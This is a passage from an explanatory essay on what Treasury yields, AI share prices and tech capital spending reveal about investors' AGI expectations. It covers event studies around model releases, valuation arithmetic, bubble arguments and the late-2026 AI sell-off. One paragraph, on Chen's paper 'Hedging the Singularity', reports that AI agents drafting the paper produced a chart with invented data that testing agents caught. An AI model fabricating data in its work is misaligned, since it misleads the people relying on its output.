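A single week is weak evidence, however. The elections may have changed what investors expected from the budget as well as from AI policy, and a change in expected inflation could have hidden a change in the real forward rate. Long-term nominal yields had also fallen just beforehand, with the 30-year yield dropping by about 0.35 percentage points between October 5 and the end of that month, by Morningstar's figures. That fall may have had nothing to do with AI, but a test starting in early October would have found a decline in long yields. Two weeks after the elections, the 30-year yield fell by 0.185 points in six trading days. When yields move this much, a small effect of AI news could easily go unnoticed in any one week.

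### Thirty dates and 5,000 random calendars

Averaging over many pieces of AI news should cancel out some of that noise. Andrews and Farboodi did this in the July 2026 version of their paper, using the 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models between November 2022 and December 2025.

Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after an AI model's release. Yields on TIPS also fell, so lower expected inflation doesn't explain the whole decline. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Early access to models by some outsiders could explain this timing, but something else could also have been moving the bond market.

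Andrews and Farboodi used permutation tests to judge whether luck could explain the falls. 5,000 times, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and measured how yields moved around them. If only 100 of the 5,000 random sets produced a fall as large as the real one, the chance of such a fall would be about 2%. They would double this to 4%, because an equally unusual rise would also have counted as a finding.

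For ten-year Treasuries, the p-value was below 0.5% when the study measured yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and 4% with 30 days on each side. But the study tested many different bonds, which made it likelier that at least one would show an effect by luck. Correcting for this raised the p-values to 3.9% for the shorter window and 13.2% for the longer one. There is therefore fairly good evidence that yields fall over the shorter window, but weaker evidence that the fall lasts six weeks.

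The permutation test assumes that laboratories choose their release dates independently, which is doubtful, since OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week in November 2025. A second test kept the actual release dates and shifted the whole history of bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Because this required data from long after each release, only 22 of the 30 dates were usable. The corrected figures were 8% and 15%, which are suggestive but above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

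Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the median Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. Metaculus defines this as a single system that can pass a hard Turing test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. The forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, with a corrected figure of 0.7% for the shorter window, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

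Chow and colleagues predict the opposite. The result is also puzzling because yields that fall on good news should rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not actually bad. Around the same 13 releases, forecasters on another Metaculus question became slightly more confident that AI would match human intelligence before 2040.

### From basis points to growth

The formula r = i + x + cg − c²v/2 links a fall in yields to a change in investors' beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi used the real interest rates that TIPS imply for years more than a decade away, to leave time for AI to affect growth. Those rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. If c is 2, each percentage point of expected growth moves the rate by two points, so the fall would match a 0.049-point cut in investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth. It would also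 match a 0.098-point cut in x, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The model counts both extinction and abundance so great that nobody needs savings as extreme outcomes, because money is useless in either case.

More uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, but it should lower them more for distant years than for nearer ones. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern.

A change of 0.049 percentage points per release adds up to 1.47 points over 30 releases. Investors who expected 2% growth before ChatGPT would now expect about 0.5%, unless other news had raised their forecasts in between. Under the alternative explanation, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points in total, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher. That is at least a 26% chance over a decade, and it is just as hard to believe that bond traders expected anything like it in November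 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi could also check part of this directly by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the price of one relative to the other. That relative price did change around releases, at least for longer bonds, so a lower chance of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation.

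The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), drew a firmer conclusion about what the falls meant. It studied 17 release dates in 2023 and 2024, including three from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The falls averaged more than 12 basis points, and the paper concluded that investors had mostly lowered their expectations of growth, of extreme outcomes, or of both. The implied change in the chance of an extreme outcome was 0.132 points per release. The newer estimate is about a quarter smaller, and the 2026 version treats lower growth as only one of several possible explanations.

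Christensen and Rudebusch's table of news, which uses much shorter windows, supports the direction of the result. A three-day window picks up less unrelated news but misses anything that leaks weeks before a release. They also corrected Andrews and Farboodi's date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to December 11, 2024, seven weeks earlier than the date in the 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper.

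### Could AI make government debt safer?

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think yields may fall because investors expect more growth. Taxes ultimately pay for government bonds, and tax revenue rises with the economy, while much government spending does not. The paper cites Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, giving bondholders less reason to fear default or inflation.

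They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, or about 4%. This already allows for growth's usual tendency to raise interest rates, which roughly halves the gain. They estimate that nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points, but also give a figure of 101 for the same scenario.

This reading implies more plausible effect sizes than the first. Ten-year nominal yields fell by an average of nine basis points over the fifteen days around each of the 17 releases in the 2025 paper. If 0.1 points of growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, each release would have raised expected growth by only about 0.013 points, or 0.2 points for all 17. This reading also doesn't assume that good news about AI makes the economy grow more slowly.

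Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a US government default, and found little change around releases. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kung, Lustig and Paron expect most of the fall in nominal yields to come from lower expected inflation and from investors wanting less extra return for holding long bonds, neither of which default insurance covers.

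Yields on TIPS and company bonds are harder to reconcile with their explanation. TIPS already protect their owners from inflation, yet TIPS yields fell too. Company bonds don't depend on the government's budget in the same way, but their yields also fell around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between company and government yields should have widened, but it did not. AI might also have made companies look safer, but that is an additional assumption.

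Congress could also give the extra revenue away. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Investors who remember this may not count on AI to repair the budget.

In the models by Maresca and Caballero, expected growth and lower yields can also go together because workers fear being left behind or because the rich save a lot. Neither model explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases.

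### Open and closed models

The results depend heavily on which models count as news. Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that owns them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added many more open-weight models, including some from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models.

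Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by roughly ten around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the average effect was close to zero. The pattern was similar for corporate bonds and weaker for TIPS, so some of the difference came from expected inflation.

If this is right, AI progress in general does not lower yields, and there is no longer a reason to infer enormous cumulative changes in beliefs. It would also count against the idea that AI makes government debt safer. If that idea were correct, yields should fall after open releases too, because a free model that raises productivity should help the budget at least as much as an expensive one.

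The pattern fits better with theories about how the gains from AI are distributed. Closed models may leave most of the gains with a few companies and their shareholders, which could lower yields. Open models may spread the gains more widely and give more firms a reason to borrow and invest, which could raise yields. Björkegren mentions both possibilities but does not test them.

Open models also tend to be less capable, and many come from Chinese laboratories, but Björkegren found no sign that either fact explained the difference. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. That conflicts with one of the main results in the 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, although his sample ended earlier and included far more open models.

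Björkegren's most reliable result is the difference between the two groups. The rise after open releases is less certain, and in some tests he could not distinguish it from the general upward trend in yields. He compared models in several ways and found that openness mattered most. Anyone who divides 47 events in enough ways will probably find one division that looks important, so this result needs checking on new releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

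### How many events are there really?

The 30 release dates give less information than 30 separate events would, because the windows around them overlap. The study covers about 800 trading days, while 30 windows of 61 days each (the release day plus 30 days on either side) add up to 1,830. An average day falls into more than two windows. In 2025, when the laboratories released models on 16 dates, the average was nearly four. Even the shorter windows add up to more days than the study period.

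Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to split each day's change in yields among the releases whose windows include that day. This works well if every release has the same effect, but they acknowledge that the estimates are harder to interpret if the effects differ. They probably do differ, since investors seem unlikely to have learned the same amount from the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4.1.

With so few separate episodes, other events can affect the results. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Investors bought Treasury bonds for safety, and yields fell sharply. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after removing any single date, so this episode alone does not produce the pattern. But when they removed certain combinations of two or three dates, yields still fell but the fall was no longer statistically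 significant.

Other checks are more reassuring. The falls around releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier appear in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 when each period is examined separately. For long bonds, the falls are unusual even compared with random selections of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. It would be a mistake to dismiss the pattern as pure chance, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

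Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the other samples end earlier. The laboratories have since released many more models, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, in a year when real yields were mostly rising. Rerunning the tests on these releases, with the dates and window length fixed beforehand, would show whether yields still fall after closed releases and rise after open ones.

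## What do share prices and AI spending imply?

AI companies' share prices are harder to interpret than government bond prices, even though a share is a claim on a company's profits and so looks like a more direct bet on AI. Good news about AI can move a share's price either way. In an appendix to their 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called trying to work out AI timelines from share prices "simply futile".

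In their theory, the prospects of a boom and of extinction both raise long-term interest rates, but the first raises share prices and the second lowers them. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 each if AGI arrived safely and $40 if it never arrived. Investors who give AGI a 20% chance and see no danger in it will pay $52. If they raise the chance to 50% but now think AGI would have a 40% chance of killing everyone, they will pay only $50, even though they are much more confident that AGI is coming.

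Competition can also pass the gains on to customers, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of whatever profits remain. Halperin told Roytburg that fear of cyberattacks might drive investors out of shares and into Treasury bonds and gold. One reader of the appendix pointed out that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors gave AGI no chance, so we can't tell from a high price how much of it comes from AGI. Halperin also objected that the two leading laboratories were private, but that objection has weakened since September because Anthropic listed its shares in November.

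### A price for half of cognitive labour

The valuation below uses round assumptions, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Employers pay $30 trillion a year for cognitive labour | $30 trillion |
| Machines do half of it in ten years | $15 trillion of wages replaced |
| Sellers of AI charge a fifth of the wage | $3 trillion of revenue |
| They keep 30% as profit | $0.9 trillion of profit |
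| Investors pay 20 times yearly profit | $18 trillion in ten years |
| Investors require 10% a year | $6.9 trillion today |

The last step divides by 2.59 (1.10^10) to discount for ten years at 10% a year. The calculation leaves out any profits before year ten and treats all sellers of AI, from chipmakers to laboratories, as one company.

The $30 trillion is a rough guess. Davidson estimated that the world pays about $50 trillion a year for all labour, so reaching $30 trillion means assuming that 60% of pay goes to cognitive work. If a billion people do such work, they earn $30,000 each on average. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the average cognitive worker's output much higher, at $175,000 a year. At that rate, $30 trillion would pay for only about 170 million people, so the paper's figure fits well-paid professionals better than the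 world's office workers. If the true wage bill is $25 trillion, the value today falls to $5.8 trillion.

Other assumptions matter more.

| Changed assumption | Value today |
|---|---|
| Sellers charge the full wage | $35 trillion |
| Sellers charge a twentieth of the wage | $1.7 trillion |
| Competition cuts profit to 10% of revenue | $2.3 trillion |
| Machines take 20 years to do half the work | $2.7 trillion |
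| Investors require 15% and pay 10 times profit | $2.2 trillion |

The last row shows how higher interest rates could lower share prices. An investor who requires a return of 10% a year and expects profits to grow by 5% a year forever can justify paying 20 times profit, since 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = 20. If AGI pushed the required return up to 15%, the same growth would justify paying only 10 times profit. Faster profit growth could offset some of this fall.

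The $35 trillion figure assumes that sellers' costs rise along with their prices. If costs stayed at $2.1 trillion while sellers charged the full wage, profits would be $12.9 trillion a year and the companies would be worth almost $100 trillion today. Sellers could charge that much only if they had a near-monopoly and their machines were better than people in some way, since employers would save no money by switching.

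### What investors pay now

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on November 19, 2026, and they closed that day at $97.17. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion for nearly the same closing price. These figures imply 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the higher one probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued.

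By December 4, Anthropic's shares stood 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). That made the company worth about $2.2 trillion on the higher share count. OpenAI, which is still private, was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*).

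Together the two laboratories are worth about $3.4 trillion, half of the $6.9 trillion in the example. That leaves the other half for Nvidia, the other chipmakers, the cloud companies and the AI businesses of Google, Meta and xAI. The $6.9 trillion also assumes that machines are certain to do half of cognitive labour in ten years. If the chance is 25%, the figure falls to $1.7 trillion, less than Anthropic alone is worth.

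So someone who expects rapid automation can still find AI shares expensive. But if sellers could charge the full wage, even a 25% chance would be worth about $9 trillion, and the laboratories might look cheap. The example understates their value in one respect, because they would still earn something if machines did only a quarter of the work. Investors who disagree about whether AI shares are cheap may disagree more about how much sellers of AGI will be able to charge than about when it will arrive.

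### Working backwards from $2.5 trillion

Companies' spending also shows what they expect. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, of the investment firm Point72, added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
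| 2025 | $381 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion |

Forecast spending for 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP, whereas telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The forecast dates from June and may already be too low. Fortune reported in October that four of the five companies planned to spend up to $740 billion this year, compared with the $690 billion forecast for those four in June.

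Wachter and Wachter then ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become to justify this spending. They assume that the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have just maintained a stock worth $620 billion. Suppose the companies now want m times as much. After a year's wear they have $465 billion left, so they must spend 620m − 465 billion dollars in the first year to reach the larger stock, then 155m billion in each of the next three years to replace the quarter that wears out. Setting the four-year total equal to the $2,452 billion in the table for 2024 to 2027 gives m = 2.7. In their model, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment only if productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold.

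This increase applies to a small part of the economy, and by itself adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The model allows for larger effects by including a 50% chance, in each of two years, that AI productivity rises 2.7-fold again.

| Further jumps in 2029 and 2030 | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

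Only the 5% comes from the spending figures. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance for each further jump because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because of evidence that another jump is that likely. The 5% leaves out any gains to companies outside the AI sector, but it is still far above Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% more productivity in ten years. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter compared the 5% with the computing boom of the 1990s.

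In the model, each year after 2030 has a 4% chance of another jump, a figure inferred from the stock market. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1% of share prices in May. Investors who require a return of 8% a year must therefore expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces roughly that growth. This inference is weak because companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than the business does, and because high share prices could be a mistake.

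In the model, expected long-run growth of about 7% a year raises the safe interest rate by only half a percentage point. The rise is small because there is no jump in most years, and a bond's price depends mainly on its value when no boom comes, as in the earlier example of a 30-year bond. The half-point figure is for a case in which AI already makes up almost the whole economy and investors are fairly averse to risk. If they are much less averse, the rate rises by about two points.

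Faster growth would also make the American government less likely to default, which Wachter and Wachter think could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the increase in yields. If they are right, investors could be expecting a large but very uncertain AI boom despite the modest real yields that Halperin takes as evidence against one. Even so, yields would be higher if investors were confident of 30% growth within ten years.

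### Do the companies know what they are doing?

The calculation shows what managers must believe if they are investing sensibly, but those beliefs could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, and give the example of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed.

When a listener on the Capitol Forum call asked whether investments generally earn enough to justify them, Jessica Wachter said her paper assumes that they do. She defended the assumption by pointing to how well America's largest companies had used their capital over the past 20 years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed. He argued that those companies had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta had failed at almost everything except Instagram and WhatsApp, both of which it bought.

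Downey's examples are selective, but so is the record Wachter relies on. Today's largest companies are large because their past investments worked, and a list of the largest companies in 2000 would have included several whose investments did not. Success in advertising and online shopping is also limited evidence that a company can forecast demand for AI.

Companies can also overspend as a group even if each behaves sensibly. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each expects to win 40% of it. Together they will build enough for a $2 trillion market. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranged from 2-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. Shares in Oracle, the most ambitious of these companies, fell on December 4 to their lowest price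 in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

Some of the spending may be defensive. If Google fears that chatbots will replace its search engine, it may build data centres just to keep the profits it already has. The investment could make sense for Google without raising the industry's profits.

Managers can also spend too little, either because they are cautious or because building less would keep prices high. Their spending would then understate what AI can do. The 2027 figure is uncertain, because none of the five companies had published a formal forecast for that year. It makes up 44% of the total, but if spending stayed at $755 billion, the implied rise in productivity would only fall from 2.7-fold to 2.4-fold.

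### Buying AI shares out of fear

High share prices may reflect people's fear of AI as well as their hopes for it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to machines. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of one appendix. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly everything else, including the proofs, from a page-and-a-half outline, and Chen corrected a few errors. The agents testing the paper caught a chart with invented data in early drafts, but Chen warns that one published proposition is incorrect. The valuations described here do follow from the model's equations.

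In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves ordinary households' share of consumption. These households then consume a quarter less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), so an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, and total dividends grow by half, so AI companies' dividends more than triple. AI shares therefore pay out most when their owners most need the money, as fire insurance does.

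If the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.1%, AI shares cost 10.4 times their dividends and other shares cost 9.8 times. At 1%, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3, so AI shares are twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. If one singularity in five would also kill everyone, AI shares fall to 20.5 times their dividends, because investors would not survive to benefit from the insurance these shares provide.

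A 1% chance each year adds up to only about 10% over a decade. If Chen is right, investors could pay very high prices for AI shares even if they think AGI will probably not arrive soon. But there is little evidence that they do. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster-growing profits could explain that equally well. Many of the workers who most need the insurance own few shares. The effect also depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy founders' stakes and private companies, so Anthropic's listing should have weakened it a little.

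Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion about how investors should treat the risk. In their model, shares do best when everybody is getting richer and needs the money least, so investors demand a return about three percentage points higher than before to hold them. In the valuation example, raising the required return from 10% to 13% would lower the value from $6.9 trillion to $5.3 trillion. If investors instead accepted 7% because they valued the shares as insurance, the value would rise to $9.2 trillion. The right adjustment depends on whether shareholders expect AI to make them richer or poorer.

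### The case for a bubble

People who think AI shares are overpriced usually start with the gap between spending and revenue. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, AI equipment has to earn 40% of its cost in the first year, because it loses 25% of its value and investors require a 15% return. The $755 billion of spending forecast for 2026 would therefore need to bring in about $300 billion in its first year, after paying for electricity and staff. Some of the spending is on warehouses and ordinary computing rather than AI, but the required income is still very large.

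OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini describes. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and reportedly has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

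An investor who buys into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion needs it to be worth $3.2 trillion in ten years to earn 10% a year. If the company then keeps 30% of revenue as profit and investors pay 20 times profit, it will need revenue of $540 billion a year. That is almost eleven times what it has now and requires growth of 27% a year for a decade. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, so this is possible, but it leaves little room for long pauses in growth.

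Part of OpenAI's trouble is that customers have good alternatives. Forlini reports that GPT-6.2 was poorly received, while Anthropic is selling strongly to businesses and Google's latest model is gaining market share. Two flat months at OpenAI therefore don't show that demand for AI has stopped growing, and the company says its revenue from businesses was running at twice the earlier rate by the end of the third quarter. But if customers switch this easily, it is hard for any laboratory to charge much, which is a concern for shareholders.

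Debt makes a disappointment more dangerous. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy the chips it rents out. In early November, the yearly cost of insuring $100 of its debt against default reached a record $12.68, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If lenders would recover 40% of their money, that price implies a roughly one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk.

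Critics also worry about circular deals, in which AI companies finance their own customers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 while OpenAI used its cloud, and that Amazon invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 relies partly on promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's chips.

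Such deals can be sound, since a supplier that lends to a promising customer does well if the customer later sells enough to outsiders. But the deals make sales within the industry weak evidence of final demand. Nvidia's revenue reached $96 billion in a single quarter this summer, up 106% from a year earlier, but much of that is the cloud companies' capital expenditure.

Data-centre use provides better evidence. Carpinelli and her co-authors, economists at the Bank of Italy, found in January that existing data centres were heavily used and that new ones could quickly recover their cost at current prices. They calculated that services from the new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them had. These findings are a serious reply to the bubble case, but they predate this year's doubling of capital expenditure and depend on prices that a glut of computing power would lower.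 The economists also warned that the equipment needs frequent replacement and that future demand is uncertain.

### The sell-off of October and November 2026

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on October 6. A month later it was down 11.9% (Associated Press, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). Almost half of the fall came on November 5, when the index lost 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. Companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion that day, and Gioino (2026) put the wider loss at $3 trillion in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD fell 17%. CoreWeave had lost at least half its value since the October record.

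Democrats had won the midterm elections two days earlier, and investors feared that new governors would pause the construction of data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that such pauses could threaten about 30% of the capacity companies expected to add in the United States in 2028. But AI shares had been sliding since mid-October. Interest rates had risen in late summer, making it harder for smaller companies to borrow, and investors increasingly doubted that the spending would pay off.

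Shares could have fallen this much without investors changing their minds about what AI will be able to do. At a required return of 10%, delaying all of a company's future profits by one year lowers its value by 9%, and delaying them by two years lowers it by 17%. Fear that local opposition would delay construction could therefore explain much of the fall in the index, though not the collapse of CoreWeave, which also has to repay its debts. Interest rates for the distant future barely moved that week, which suggests that long-run expectations had not changed much.

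Anthropic's listing two weeks later supports the same conclusion. Its shares rose 17% on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By December 1 other AI shares were recovering (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*).

Three days later, just after the news about OpenAI's revenue came out, the Nasdaq fell 2.4%. Nvidia lost almost 8% after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Senators had questioned Huang the day before about Nvidia chips that ended up in China. SoftBank, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day's trading in Tokyo. Yet more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), and Anthropic's shares were roughly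 flat. Investors seemed to be changing their minds about which AI companies would make money rather than giving up on AI.

### Railways, cables and chips

Investors in earlier technologies often lost money even when the technology succeeded. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, though the railways carried passengers for generations. American income per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, the period that Wachter and Wachter call the railroad era. But companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt in the depression of the 1890s.

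Investors who expected the internet to change the economy were right, but their returns depended heavily on when they bought. The Nasdaq Composite peaked at 5,049 in March 2000, fell 78% by October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015. On December 4, 2026, it closed at 24,187. Someone who bought at the peak and held until then earned about 6% a year before dividends, roughly what a 30-year Treasury bond paid in March 2000. Someone who bought at the bottom earned almost 14% a year.

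Jessica Wachter thinks today's AI spending resembles the fibre-optic boom more than the mania for dotcom shares. In 2000, investors valued the handheld-computer maker Palm more highly than 3Com, which made no sense because 3Com owned most of Palm. She does not think price-earnings ratios are far out of line today. The companies that laid too much cable lost money, but the cables are now in use, and she warns against becoming too cautious as a result of those losses, because it is also possible to invest too little.

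The comparison with cables is less reassuring for the owners of AI chips. A cable can lie unused for ten years and still carry traffic when demand arrives. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, $100 billion of them will be worth less than $6 billion after ten years. A company that bought its chips ten years too early would have to replace them, though the buildings and power connections should last much longer.

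## Why might investors be wrong, and could anyone profit from it?

If share and bond prices do not reflect a good chance of AGI within ten years, either the people who expect it are mistaken or something has stopped them from correcting prices. Traders can normally profit by buying what is too cheap and selling what is too expensive, and their trades correct the prices. Anyone who thinks investors are badly wrong about AI therefore has to explain why better-informed people haven't already made those trades.

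### What stops informed traders

A mistake that takes years to correct is worth much less to a trader than one that is corrected quickly. If a $100 share is really worth $150 and other investors recognise this within a year, the trader earns an extra 50%. If they take ten years, the extra return is about 4% a year, and fees or bad luck can easily use that up.

Betting that a price will fall is even harder. The usual method is to sell short, which means borrowing an asset, selling it and hoping to buy it back later for less. In the meantime, the short seller pays the lender a fee, plus any interest or dividends on the asset. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, recalls that investors who bet against American subprime mortgages between 2005 and 2008 paid such costs for years. They also relied for their winnings on the banks they predicted would fail.

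Michael Burry, the best known of those investors, was right about the mortgages, but his clients nearly forced him out before he could collect. Clients can't easily tell a fund manager who is early from one who is wrong, so a manager who loses 30% in the second year of a ten-year bet may be out of business before the bet can pay off.

### A bet that pays when money no longer matters

Betting on AGI poses a difficulty that betting against subprime mortgages did not. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that anyone who expected AGI soon could profit by betting on higher interest rates. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the winnings might come too late, when the investors were dead or so rich that money hardly mattered to them.

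The writer asked readers to imagine a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns it on the last day gets almost no benefit from it, so nobody should pay for it the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. People who expect AGI soon would do better to spend more now.

Their spending would barely affect interest rates. The world saves between a quarter and a third of its income, which is $30 trillion to $40 trillion a year if the world economy is worth $120 trillion. A billionaire who spent an extra $100 million a year would reduce world saving by about 0.0003%. The writer concluded that rates would rise only once tens of millions of people saved less, so rates roughly reflect what well-off American and European consumers expect. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, expected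 share prices to be more accurate than interest rates, because analysts are paid to predict share prices, while nobody pays an analyst to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that a client can decide how much to spend.

The counter-reply is that prices would move before AGI came. In the earlier example of a 30-year bond, investors pay $32.56 if they see a 20% chance of a boom starting in year ten, and $8.25 if they see an 80% chance. Someone who sells the bond short at the higher price and buys it back at the lower one gains about $24. The short seller would have seven years to spend that gain before the boom if other investors raised their estimates in year three, but almost no time if they did so just before the boom began.

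So the trade is partly a bet on when other people will change their minds, as the forum writer pointed out. But the writer exaggerated how many people would have to change their saving. Prices can move with little trading when everyone has seen the same news, as when a company announces bad results overnight and its shares open lower the next morning. If AI takes over cognitive labour gradually, companies will also borrow to build data centres while money still matters as much as ever, which could push up interest rates whatever consumers believe. The writer's objection is much stronger against bets on a sudden boom or sudden extinction.

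It also assumes that money loses its value, which the writer accepted only for the sake of argument. If AI takes people's jobs and governments don't share out the gains, savings could matter more after AGI than before.

### Believers with too little money

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, replied on the forum that he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it. They mostly bought AI shares, which offered better returns than a bet on interest rates. In his view, they had too little money to set prices. Even if investors with $1 trillion expected AGI soon, they could buy only a small part of the chip, cloud and AI industries, and a larger group of other investors would sell to them as prices rose.

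Suppose believers control 5% of the money in a market and think a share is worth $200, while everyone else thinks it is worth $100. If the price is roughly an average weighted by money, it will be about $105. If the believers then double their money while everyone else's stays the same, they will still control less than 10% of the total.

Defenders of the 2023 post answered that prices in an efficient market can be right even if most investors are wrong, because the best-informed traders have the most to gain, so they trade the most and determine the price, as in the story of the lithium producers. This works well when the informed few know a fact. In 1954, most investors had no opinion about which metal went into a hydrogen bomb, so they had no reason to bet against those who knew. But investors who doubt that AGI is near have an opinion, and they will sell to believers as confidently as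 the believers buy.

Believers have much more money than they had in 2023. The best-known fund built on the idea, Situational Awareness, had $45 billion at its peak, and the founders and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic own part of two companies worth about $3.4 trillion. Their combined wealth is still small beside the $39 trillion of American government debt. Shulman's argument has therefore weakened more for AI shares than for bonds.

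### Do investors still ignore AGI?

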